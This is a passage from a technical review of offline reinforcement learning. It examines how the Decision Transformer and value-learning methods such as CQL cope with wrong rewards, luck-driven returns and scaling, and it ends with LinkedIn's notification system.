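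A policy can also be robust to reward errors because it makes little use of rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Decision Transformers on D4RL data after replacing every reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with its own negative. They found that the method was "mostly insensitive to reward quality" on datasets where longer runs earn more. The medium-replay data are a harder test because they contain more varied behaviour. The table shows how many steps the simulated body took on average before it fell or reached the 1,000-step limit:

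| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 197 | 276 |
| Behaviour cloning | 345 | 313 |
| Decision Transformer, true rewards | 935 | 776 |
| Decision Transformer, all rewards zero | 742 | 756 |
| Decision Transformer, random rewards | 836 | 842 |
| Decision Transformer, negated rewards | 826 | 741 |

When every reward is zero, every return-to-go is zero and carries no information. The Decision Transformer still stayed upright more than twice as long as the cloned policy. Its history, larger network or training method must account for most of that difference. However, Li and colleagues also removed the final step of each fall from the data with altered rewards, which may have helped.

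The random rewards are more informative than they seem. Over 1,000 steps they add up to about 500, with a standard deviation of only 9. The return therefore mostly measures how long a run lasted, and conditioning on a high target return still means conditioning on a long run.

These tasks reward speed as well as staying upright. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, the methods Li and colleagues tested generally scored lower with altered rewards than with true ones. Accurate returns can still improve a policy, but the Decision Transformer learns much of its skill from the recorded states and actions, so it can keep much of that skill when the returns are wrong.

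## What happens when high returns come from luck?

A policy conditioned on a high return imitates the trajectories that earned one, including those that were merely lucky. Repeating the actions from the lucky ones won't reliably reproduce their outcomes, so the policy may get a lower return than the one requested.

### Two choices that mislead a perfect learner

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem with tasks that consist of a single choice. In one, a safe action always pays 0.9, while a gamble pays 1 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time. The highest return in the data is 1, so a user might well ask for it. The reweighting formula then gives:

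$$\pi(\text{safe}) = 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.05} = 0, \qquad \pi(\text{gamble}) = 0.5 \times \frac{0.1}{0.05} = 1$$

With a target return of 1, the policy always gambles, because the safe action never gives a return of exactly 1. Its average return is 0.1, whereas the behaviour policy averaged 0.5. A target of 0.9 would fix this, but the user would have to know that 0.9 is the highest return a policy can reliably achieve.

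In the other task, no target works. The better action pays 1 with a probability of 0.9, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10 per cent of the time. The worse action pays 1 with a probability of 0.1 and accounts for the rest of the data. With a target of 1, the formula gives:

$$\pi(\text{better}) = 0.1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.18} = 0.5$$

The policy earns 0.5 on average, although always taking the better action would earn 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and with that target the policy chooses the better action about 1 per cent of the time.

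More data would not help in either task, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. Cloning only the trajectories that returned 1 would lead to the same choices. A value learner would compare the average returns of the two actions and choose correctly in both tasks.

### Why added poor data can now do harm

In a deterministic task, extra failures don't affect a perfect return-conditioned learner. But when a poor action sometimes succeeds by luck, adding more examples of it also adds lucky successes. In the table, the number of runs with the better action stays at 100 while the number with the worse action increases. The target return is 1.

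| Runs with the worse action | Successes from the better action | Lucky successes from the worse action | Chance of choosing the better action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 9,900 | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0.17 |

A value learner's estimates would stay at 0.9 and 0.1 throughout. So when returns depend partly on luck, even a perfect Decision Transformer can perform worse as poor data accumulate.

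In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in FrozenLake, a simulated task in which an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. They recorded 100 trajectories and made some of the actions random. When 30 per cent of the actions were random, the Decision Transformer did about as well as a method they had designed to handle luck. At 70 per cent, it did little better than plain cloning, while their method still performed reasonably well. A shortage of good examples can't fully explain the decline, since their method learned from the same data.

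The same pattern could explain why return-conditioned policies fell behind plain cloning in Rawat's pricing simulation, where demand was random.

### When imitating success is safe

Return conditioning is not always harmful when returns depend on luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that when every trajectory either succeeds or fails, a policy that perfectly imitates the successful ones succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy. In the task where the better action is rarely recorded, this imitation raises the success rate from 0.18 to 0.5.

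For a single choice, Russo's result gives the exact size of the gain. If *Q(a)* is the success rate of action *a*, and the behaviour policy β chooses the actions, then

$$\frac{\text{new success rate} - \text{old success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(a)}{\text{mean of } Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Here the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the relative gain is 178 per cent. The gain is tiny when actions have similar success rates. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, imitating the successful attempts raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

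The guarantee applies only if "success" matches what the user wants. In the task with the safe action and the gamble, it doesn't match if only a return of 1 counts as success. For returns between 0 and 1, Russo describes a faithful alternative that labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its return. The safe action would then count as a success 90 per cent of the time and the gamble 10 per cent. A policy that imitated the successes would choose the safe action 90 per cent of the time and earn 0.82 on average, instead of 0.1.

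A high threshold can still be useful if it isn't too high. Russo considers 100 equally common actions. One has an average return of 0.9 and varies little, while the others are volatile, averaging 0.5 but often giving returns near 0 or 1. The good action returns more than 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a typical volatile one, so a threshold of 0.8 favours the good action. But it returns more than 0.99 only about 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a typical volatile one, so with a threshold of 0.99 the policy favours the volatile actions. Asking a Decision Transformer for a very high return can also make it favour volatile actions over better ones.

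### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer on three tasks with a large element of chance.

In the gambling task, one action always pays 1. A small gamble pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, and a large gamble pays 5 or −15. The behaviour policy chooses among the three at random. Among the trajectories that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third won the small gamble. A perfect learner with a target of 1 would therefore earn

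$$\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

With a target of 5, it would always take the large gamble and lose 5 on average.

In Connect Four, players drop pieces into columns and try to get four in a row. The opponent had a 20 per cent chance of failing to use the rightmost column. Some of the data came from a policy that always played in that column, relying on this lapse. A win earned 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

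The third task was a version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges matching tiles while new ones appear at random. Making a 128 tile earned a reward of 1. The data mixed random play with expert play.

Paster and colleagues also proposed a remedy called ESPER, which replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar behaviour:

1. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, but penalises clusters that help to predict what the environment does next.
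2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on these averages instead of the actual returns.

In the gambling task, the penalty keeps wins and losses from the small gamble in the same cluster, because separating them would make the outcome easier to predict. That cluster has an average return of −2.5, and only the safe action averages 1, so a model given a target return of 1 now chooses the safe action every time.

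The method rests on a theorem about which goals a perfect return-conditioned learner can reliably achieve. If *z* is the label that the policy receives, such as a return or a cluster average, the requirement is

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\, a_t,\, z)$$

In words, the label must not reveal anything about how chance will turn out.

These are the highest scores each method reached, averaged over three training runs. The best possible score is 1 in every task.

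| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling result closely matches the theory. The Connect Four result is less certain, because Paster and colleagues give the Decision Transformer's score as 0.8 in their summary of results but write elsewhere that it could not average more than 0.2. CQL's score lies between these figures, so it is unclear which method did better. On 2048, training on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve the Decision Transformer. However, Wang and colleagues' Decision Transformer scored 0.93 on the same game, so the result may depend heavily on the data or the implementation.

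CQL's scores also show that value learning doesn't automatically deal with chance in practice, even though it aims to estimate average outcomes.

ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its clustering can be sensitive to the training settings. Yang and colleagues add that it does not account for random rewards, and that two very different kinds of behaviour can have the same average return, in which case the policy may mix them.

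### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the return with a learned summary *z* of what happens next in the trajectory. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions but not about chance. The method expresses this as two constraints on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(r_t;\, z \mid \text{history},\, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \text{history},\, a_t) = 0$$

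The first constraint covers random rewards, which ESPER leaves out. During training, a penalty pushes the summary towards meeting both.

It isn't obvious which summaries lead to high returns, so the method also trains a network to predict the average return for each one. To act, the method generates many possible summaries, picks the one with the highest predicted return and gives it to the policy. Yang and colleagues proved that the policy will earn the predicted return on average if the constraints hold, the data reflect the real environment and the networks make no errors.

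"Dichotomy of Control" tested its method on the task in which the better action is rarely recorded, using 1,000 samples. Return conditioning and cloning only the successes each chose the two actions about equally often, as the formula predicts. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result.

Yang and colleagues also added noise to actions in several simulated robot tasks, both when recording the data and when testing the policies. Dichotomy of Control generally did better than the Decision Transformer, especially on harder tasks such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid. These results are more relevant to luck than results with noise only at test time, because the noise also affected the recorded returns. They acknowledge that their method can't stitch trajectories together.

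### When the luck is a weak opponent

In a game, a player may win because the opponent played badly. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate problem, because a later opponent may not make the same mistakes. ESPER's averages don't solve it, since they are accurate only if opponents keep playing as they did in the data.

In one example game, either of two opening moves can lead to a return of 6 if the opponent replies badly. Against the best reply, one move earns 0 and the other earns 1. Conditioning a Decision Transformer on a return of 6 does not favor the safer move, since both moves can lead to that return.

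Their method replaces each return-to-go with an estimate of the worst-case return, assuming that the opponent replies as well as possible and the player then does the same. Ignoring chance, the estimate for action *a* in state *s* is

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \min_{\bar a}\Big[r + \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where *ā* is the opponent's reply and the method considers only moves found in the data. To approximate the minimum, it penalises overestimates 99 times as heavily as underestimates. If two equally common replies lead to returns of 0 and 6, the estimate settles at 0.06, whereas an ordinary average would be 3.

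The table shows average returns in Connect Four against opponents of varying strength. An opponent that is 70 per cent optimal, for example, plays the best move 70 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

| Opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
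| 100% optimal | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

The worst-case version did best against most opponents, but all three methods lost almost every game against a perfect opponent. In simulated robot tasks where an adversary interfered with the movements, the worst-case version had a higher worst-case return than the Decision Transformer on eight of nine datasets, though scores often varied widely between training runs.

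The worst-case estimates ignore chance, so rare lucky outcomes can still mislead the method. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example in which two moves always pay 8. If the opponent replies well and the player then chooses correctly, a third move pays 5 with probability 0.9 or 15 with probability 0.1, for an average of 6. The worst-case method can overvalue this move because of the possible 15.

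Their revised method averages over chance outcomes before assuming the opponent makes its best reply. It had the highest average worst-case return across five small artificial games, but they did not test it on larger tasks. Both worst-case methods also use bootstrapping, which the Decision Transformer avoids.

### What noise at test time shows

Bhargava and colleagues also studied the effect of chance, using policies already trained on the D4RL locomotion data. During testing, they added random noise to some of the actions the policies chose. In the moderate setting, they added noise a quarter of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and in the stronger setting, half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

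With medium-expert data and moderate noise, the performance of the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning fell by similar proportions. With medium-replay data and strong noise, CQL's performance fell less than that of the other two. Bhargava and colleagues concluded that CQL is the better choice when the data are poor and the environment is highly random.

This experiment tests how well a policy recovers from disturbances. It can't show what happens when a policy learns from lucky trajectories, because the training data came from deterministic tasks. CQL may have an advantage here because it doesn't use a target return. When the Decision Transformer loses reward after a disturbance, its target return can be too high for its current state.

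To test the effect of luck, the noise would also have to be present while the data is recorded, as it was in Yang and colleagues' work. Researchers could then add more and more poor trajectories from the same noisy environment to see whether luck weakens the Decision Transformer's tolerance of poor data.

### The defence that many tasks are nearly deterministic

There is little reason to attribute the Decision Transformer's results on D4RL locomotion and Robomimic to luck, because Bhargava and colleagues describe these tasks as deterministic. Their starting positions can vary, but this doesn't affect Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee, because the policy observes where it starts. Paster and colleagues also describe most offline benchmarks as deterministic or nearly so, including Atari, even though its replay data contains randomly repeated actions.

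A small amount of chance may also do little harm. In the task where the better action was rarely recorded, suppose the success rates were 99 and 1 per cent instead of 90 and 10, and the mixture of data stayed the same. A policy with a target return of 1 would then choose the better action 92 per cent of the time instead of 50.

Štrupl and colleagues proved a more general result for upside-down reinforcement learning, which repeatedly collects data and retrains. It behaves nearly optimally in environments that have finitely many states and actions and are close enough to deterministic. Their results for unlimited rounds of retraining need further conditions, such as a single best policy or a modified training rule that always keeps some randomness. They also found that performance can change abruptly around some nondeterministic environments.

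These results measure the chance of reaching the requested goal, which can differ from earning the highest average return. In the task with the safe action and the gamble, gambling is the only way to earn exactly 1, so it is the right choice for that goal. It remains the only choice even if the chance of winning falls to one in a million, provided the data contain a win. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound is consistent with this because it depends on the amount of randomness divided by the return coverage, and both shrink as wins become rarer.

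Chance is harder to avoid outside these benchmarks. Paster and colleagues give the examples of driving and conversation, where much of the apparent randomness comes from things the agent can't observe.

### How to tell whether luck matters

A practitioner can start by searching the dataset for cases where the same action was taken in nearly the same state. If the next states or rewards differ more than the small differences between the starting states would explain, the environment is random or the dataset omits something important.

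Paster and colleagues' theorem suggests a more direct test, which is to train two networks to predict the next state and reward. Both receive the history and the action, and the second also receives the return-to-go. If the second network predicts new trajectories better, the return probably contains information about luck. In the gambling task, for example, the first network could only predict even odds of winning the small gamble, while the second could predict the result from the return-to-go. When Paster and colleagues trained several versions of ESPER on this task, the versions whose labels helped to predict the environment performed worse.

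The comparison is less reliable if the networks predict poorly, because the return might make up for a weakness in the first network. It also can't distinguish true chance from hidden information, but both cause the same problem for a policy that can't see or control them.

If the trained policy is safe to run, practitioners can try several target returns that are common in the data and average the return achieved for each over many runs. Luck is a likely cause if the average return falls as the target rises. If it levels off, the policy may be responding only weakly to the target. Targets outside the range of returns in the data can fail even in a deterministic task.

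Russo suggests measuring how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy, which requires no new runs. If the two are almost the same, imitating success has achieved little. A large difference is a good sign only if the definition of success matches the user's aim. In the task with the safe action and the gamble, a target of 1 changes the policy greatly and makes it much worse.

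## Does the pattern hold with more data and larger models?

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and at most a few million recorded steps. Bhargava and colleagues say that the Decision Transformer "scales more robustly", meaning that its score holds up as poor trajectories are added to good ones. Scaling can also mean collecting more data of the same mixture or training a network with more parameters. A method could improve with a larger network and still score lower when the data get worse, so each kind of scaling has to be tested separately.

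### Four Atari games

Bhargava and colleagues studied the second and third kinds of scaling on Breakout, Qbert, Seaquest and Pong. The Decision Transformer's average score rose reliably until the dataset reached 1.5 million steps, and five times as much data gave 2.5 times the score. Even 1.5 million steps is a small sample of the Atari replay data.

Adding layers to the network did little by itself. These are the scores for several depths, on the scale where 100 is a professional player:

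| Layers | Source of the data | Breakout | Qbert | Seaquest | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Whole training history | 212.6 ± 38.6 | 29.2 ± 10.8 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 70.9 ± 34.6 |
| 16 | Whole training history | 212.7 ± 37.0 | 29.0 ± 10.8 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 73.8 ± 37.4 |
| 32 | Whole training history | 206.1 ± 45.7 | 32.2 ± 9.1 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 66.4 ± 40.8 |
| 64 | Whole training history | 177.6 ± 102.8 | 27.7 ± 6.0 | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 36.0 ± 43.3 |
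| 6 | Last fifth of training | 188.4 ± 67.4 | 33.9 ± 12.5 | 3.5 ± 0.7 | 65.9 ± 38.1 |

Widening the network didn't help either. On Breakout, the score fell from 229.6 to 59.7 when the vector for each item grew from 128 numbers to 1,024. Larger networks slightly outperformed smaller ones only when the data grew too, so Bhargava and colleagues advise collecting more data before enlarging the model.

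In the first and last rows of the table, the six-layer network did about as well on a sample from the agents' whole training history, including their earliest attempts, as on a sample from only the last fifth. This fits the claim that the Decision Transformer tolerates poor data, although the agents may have been playing well long before the last fifth, in which case much of the whole history was good data too.

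The 2.5-fold gain in the four-game average mostly reflects Breakout, which supplies about two thirds of the total score in the table's first row. The experiment shows that the Decision Transformer benefits from more data of the same mixture, but not that it benefits more than CQL or behaviour cloning, which Bhargava and colleagues didn't run in this experiment.

### One network for 41 games

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had already trained a single network to play 41 Atari games. They used 100 million steps per game from two DQN training runs, 200 times as many as Chen and colleagues used for each game. The data were unfiltered and ranged from beginner to expert play.

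They also changed how the policy gets its target. A user can't easily choose a sensible return for every moment of 41 games, so the network predicts the return-to-go itself. The program then shifts this prediction towards high returns:

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(R \mid \text{history})\; e^{\,\kappa (R - R_{\text{low}})/(R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})}$$

Lee and colleagues set κ to 10 and let returns run from −20 to 100. If the network gives a return of 12 a probability of 95 per cent and a return of 60 a probability of 5 per cent, the weighting multiplies the odds of the higher return by about 55, and the program picks it 74 per cent of the time. The program still never picks a return to which the network gives zero probability. It repeats this process at every step, whereas the original Decision Transformer starts with one target and subtracts rewards from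 it.

The largest network, with 200 million parameters, scored 126 per cent of human level, and the recorded play scored 101 per cent. Both figures are *interquartile means*, averages over the middle half of the games, which limit the effect of a few extreme scores. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the recorded agents had to cope with randomly repeated actions, which Lee, Nachum and colleagues switched off for testing.

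Performance rose steadily as the networks grew from 10 million to 200 million parameters. Most sizes had only one training run, but five runs of the 40-million-parameter network averaged 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest network's lead is therefore unlikely to be noise. Bhargava and colleagues probably saw no benefit from larger networks because they had too little data to make use of the extra parameters.

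CQL did not improve with network size. Lee and colleagues attribute this to bootstrapping, which they consider less stable in larger networks. On the raw scores, the best Decision Transformer beat the best CQL network on 33 of the 41 games.

However, CQL used an older image-processing network called Impala instead of a transformer. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the network, Lee and colleagues also trained a return-conditioned policy with Impala. This policy beat CQL at every size they compared but did clearly worse than the Decision Transformer, so both the training method and the transformer seemed to help.

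CQL also got much less training. It processed about 256 million single steps, while the Decision Transformer processed about 20 billion short sequences. Larger batches hardly changed CQL's results in tests, so the difference in training may not explain the gap, but the two methods were not compared with equal amounts of training.

### Filtering when data are plentiful

The same study includes a better test of filtering on Atari than the one by Chen and colleagues, whose top-10% clone was trained on only 50,000 steps per game. Lee and colleagues kept the top 10% of trajectories from a dataset 200 times larger than Chen and colleagues' full dataset, and trained 40-million-parameter networks on either the filtered or the full data.

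Filtering the data improved behaviour cloning but made the Decision Transformer worse. The Decision Transformer trained on all the data also beat behaviour cloning on the filtered data. These results are some of the best evidence that a return-conditioned policy learns something from the trajectories a filter would discard, because a shortage of data is less likely to explain why the filtered models did worse here.

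The recorded play averaged about human level, so the discarded 90 per cent included a lot of competent play. The result therefore doesn't show that the worst trajectories helped. Lee and colleagues tried only one cut-off, and keeping the top half might have worked as well as keeping everything.

### The challenge from value learning

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, argued that CQL had failed to scale because of design choices and not because of bootstrapping. They pointed out that the return-conditioned Impala policy had also got worse as it grew. Their version of CQL, called Scaled Q-learning, made three changes:

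- **A different network.** They replaced Impala with a ResNet, a standard design for recognising images, in sizes up to about 80 million parameters.
- **Distributions instead of single values.** For each action, the network predicts a probability for each of many possible returns. With the largest network in this test, the median score rose from 59.5 to 98.9 per cent of human level.
- **Normalised features.** The network rescales its internal description of each image to a fixed length. In a smaller test on six games, this raised the median score of the same network from 80.4 to 98.0 per cent.

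With these changes, larger networks performed better. Removing the penalty on untried actions still lowered the average score.

They tested two datasets covering 40 games. The larger one contained all 50 million steps from one training run per game, and the smaller one contained only the first fifth of each run. The scores are interquartile means, as percentages of human level:

| Data | Total steps | Recorded play | Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
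|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 400 million | 51 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| All of training | 2 billion | 93.5 | 111.8 | 114.1 |

On the poor data, Scaled Q-learning scored 47 points higher than the Decision Transformer, or two and a half times as high, although the Decision Transformer had more than twice as many parameters. On the full data, the two were within 2.3 points of each other. Each main result comes from a single training run, so the small gap means little, but the 47-point gap is far larger than the variation Lee and colleagues found between runs.

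The two datasets differ in an important way from those in Bhargava and colleagues' main experiment, so this result does not necessarily contradict the claim that the Decision Transformer tolerates poor data. The full dataset contains all the poor data plus four times as much later play, most of it better. The Decision Transformer did well on the full dataset and failed on the poor data alone, so a large amount of beginner play did no obvious harm when good play was also available.

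We would expect this from the reweighting formula, and Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues also argue that learning from the poor data requires stitching.

The formula doesn't explain why the Decision Transformer scored well below the recorded play. Copying the data should have given about 51. Some of the highest returns in early training may have come from luck, and the procedure for choosing targets favours high returns. A single network may also have struggled to learn 40 games from inconsistent beginner play. The smaller dataset had a fifth as many steps, so it differed in quantity as well as quality.

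Bhargava and colleagues cite this study and say their findings agree with it. Their advice to prefer the Decision Transformer for low-quality data therefore applies only when the data also contain enough good behaviour to imitate.

### Value learning with a billion parameters

In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) applied value learning to larger networks, with 32 million to 988 million parameters, and trained them on 132 control tasks, 30 of them on real robots. In an *actor-critic* method, one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. The critic in this study learns by bootstrapping. To keep the actor close to the data, the researchers gave plain imitation three quarters of the weight in the actor's loss and improvement according to the critic one quarter.

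They compared this method with two clones that used the same design of network. One trained only on successful episodes. The other trained on everything and had a critic that played no part in choosing actions. These are the success rates for the simulated robot-arm tasks, as percentages:

| Task | Recorded behaviour | Filtered cloning | Cloning with an unused critic | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
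| Building pyramids | 75 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| Building towers | 75 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| Inserting gears | 97 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Stacking two objects | 28 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 55.0 |

The critic made a large difference when the data were poor but little when they were good. On real robots, a version with a weight tuned for each dataset stacked objects successfully 69.8 per cent of the time, against 7.1 per cent for the clone.

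These results weaken the view that selecting good trajectories is enough, at least for poor data and large networks. But the filtered clone may not have been a strong baseline, because it succeeded less often than the recorded behaviour on all of these tasks, despite imitating only successes.

Springenberg and colleagues then let the robots practise and added their attempts to the data. After three rounds and about 196,000 new episodes, the success rate had risen from 69.8 to 93.2 per cent. Each round came from a better policy than the last, so the quality of the data rose along with the amount.

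They also estimated that the best network size grows roughly in proportion to *C*<sup>0.92</sup> for the actor-critic method and *C*<sup>0.83</sup> for cloning, where *C* is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best network would be about 8.3 times larger for the actor-critic method and about 6.7 times larger for cloning. Performance also improved faster with computation for the actor-critic method.

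So value learning can benefit from more parameters, contrary to what Lee and colleagues found for CQL. But the study didn't test a return-conditioned policy, so it can't show which of the two approaches scales better.

### Long tasks and a billion steps

More data and larger models do not solve every problem for value learning. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four difficult simulated tasks. In one task, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to requested positions, and in another, a humanoid has to find its way through a giant maze. The recorded behaviour, such as picking up random cubes, was not aimed at completing the tasks, but it covered the skills they require.

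Park and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and three offline reinforcement learning methods, including Implicit Q-Learning. None solved all four tasks even with a billion steps of data, and every method failed completely on the eight-cube task. Scores often levelled off far below 100 per cent as data were added. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

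They blame the length of the tasks, because bootstrapping errors accumulate over a long chain of updates. One way to shorten the chain is to add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate:

$$y_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+n-1} + \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n}, a)$$

With *n* = 1, this is ordinary bootstrapping. If *n* reaches the end of the run, the target is the return-to-go, with no estimate included. Park and colleagues compared *n* = 1 with *n* = 64 on an artificial task in which the agent must choose the right action in up to 4,096 consecutive states. The longest version requires a chain of about 4,096 updates with *n* = 1 and 64 updates with *n* = 64. Performance fell faster with *n* = 1 as the task grew longer.

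Summing several rewards also improved results on the large robot tasks. This supports one of the two arguments for returns-to-go, that learning is easier without long chains of bootstrapping. But when the data are poor, the summed rewards include the effects of the recorded mistakes. Summing a moderate number of rewards, *n*, limits both problems.

Park and colleagues did not test a Decision Transformer on these tasks, so their results don't show that it would have solved them. It may also learn poorly from undirected data. Bhargava and colleagues trained it on data collected by exploring without rewards, with the rewards added afterwards, and it performed worse than CQL. In one set of runs on a walking task, target returns from 200 to 800 all produced scores between 120 and 132. Those runs used only 200,000 steps of data and 150 training updates, so the results may reflect too little training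 more than the method itself.

### Judging actions by their advantage

The robot policy that Springenberg and colleagues trained doesn't use the raw return. It relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*V*(*s*) is the average value over the actions the policy might take. The critic's part of the loss pushes the actor towards a reweighted policy:

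$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\; e^{A(s,a)/\eta}$$

A smaller η makes the policy favour high-advantage actions more strongly. The formula resembles the one for a perfect return-conditioned learner, which also multiplies each action's probability by a factor. Here the factor depends on the action's average outcome, whereas for the return-conditioned learner it depends on how often the action led to a particular return.

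This matters when returns depend on luck. In the earlier example, the better action succeeds 90 per cent of the time but is rare in the data. Its advantage is 0.72, and the worse action's is −0.08. With η set to 0.1, the new policy chooses the better action 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 per cent when conditioning on a return of 1.

A policy could also take the advantage as an input instead of the return-to-go, which would remove the need to choose a realistic target. If a robot has dropped a part and can earn at most 3 more points of reward, the data has no examples of earning 10 from that state, but some of the actions recorded there are still better than average.

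Using advantages as labels requires training a critic first, which brings back either bootstrapping errors or, if the critic learns from whole returns, the limits on stitching described earlier. The success of advantages on poor robot data suggests that a policy needs some way to tell good actions from bad, but not that the label has to be a return-to-go.

### LinkedIn's notifications

The Decision Transformer has also replaced CQL in a large commercial system, which LinkedIn uses to decide whether to send a user a push notification, show a badge on the app or do nothing. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the change. Most of the researchers worked at LinkedIn, so this is a company's account of its own system.

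Their model tracks several returns at once, including clicks, visits and a penalty for sending too much. It predicts the range of likely returns for each user and then uses a high but plausible value as the target, typically around the 70th percentile. In week-long tests on 2 per cent of users, they measured these changes:

| Comparison | Sessions | Notifications sent | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
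| Final Decision Transformer against CQL | +0.72% | −1.68% | no significant change |
| Basic version, one step of context and fixed targets | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
| Effect of predicting the targets | no significant change | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Effect of a longer context | +0.21% | −0.19% | no significant change |

About 70 per cent of the gain in sessions came from the basic version, which used no history and gave whole groups of users the same targets. The final version also sent fewer notifications, mostly because it predicted its targets.

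But the Decision Transformer had more information than the CQL policy it replaced. Ocejo and colleagues report that it trained stably as they increased the number of input features more than tenfold. When they gave the richer features to a CQL agent with a larger network, they couldn't get a stable or effective policy. Some of the gain in the live test may therefore come from the added features rather than the change of algorithm.

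They also say that CQL policies trained on the same data could behave very differently, while the Decision Transformer was much more consistent. That consistency let them cut the number of candidate models by more than a factor of three. They do not report any measurements of CQL's instability or say whether they tried the changes that had made CQL scale on Atari.

The deployment doesn't test tolerance of poor data. The training data came from one week of running the existing CQL policy with some random actions mixed in, so most of the recorded decisions were probably reasonable. The number of features grew, which is different from all three kinds of scaling. The deployment's stability is still useful evidence for anyone who has to retrain such a system regularly.

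The tests also show that the policy responds to the target return. Ocejo and colleagues ran a separate live test for each setting, and the click-through rate among real users rose when they raised the target for clicks. They did not test a version without returns or a policy cloned from the best trajectories, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from returns-to-go.
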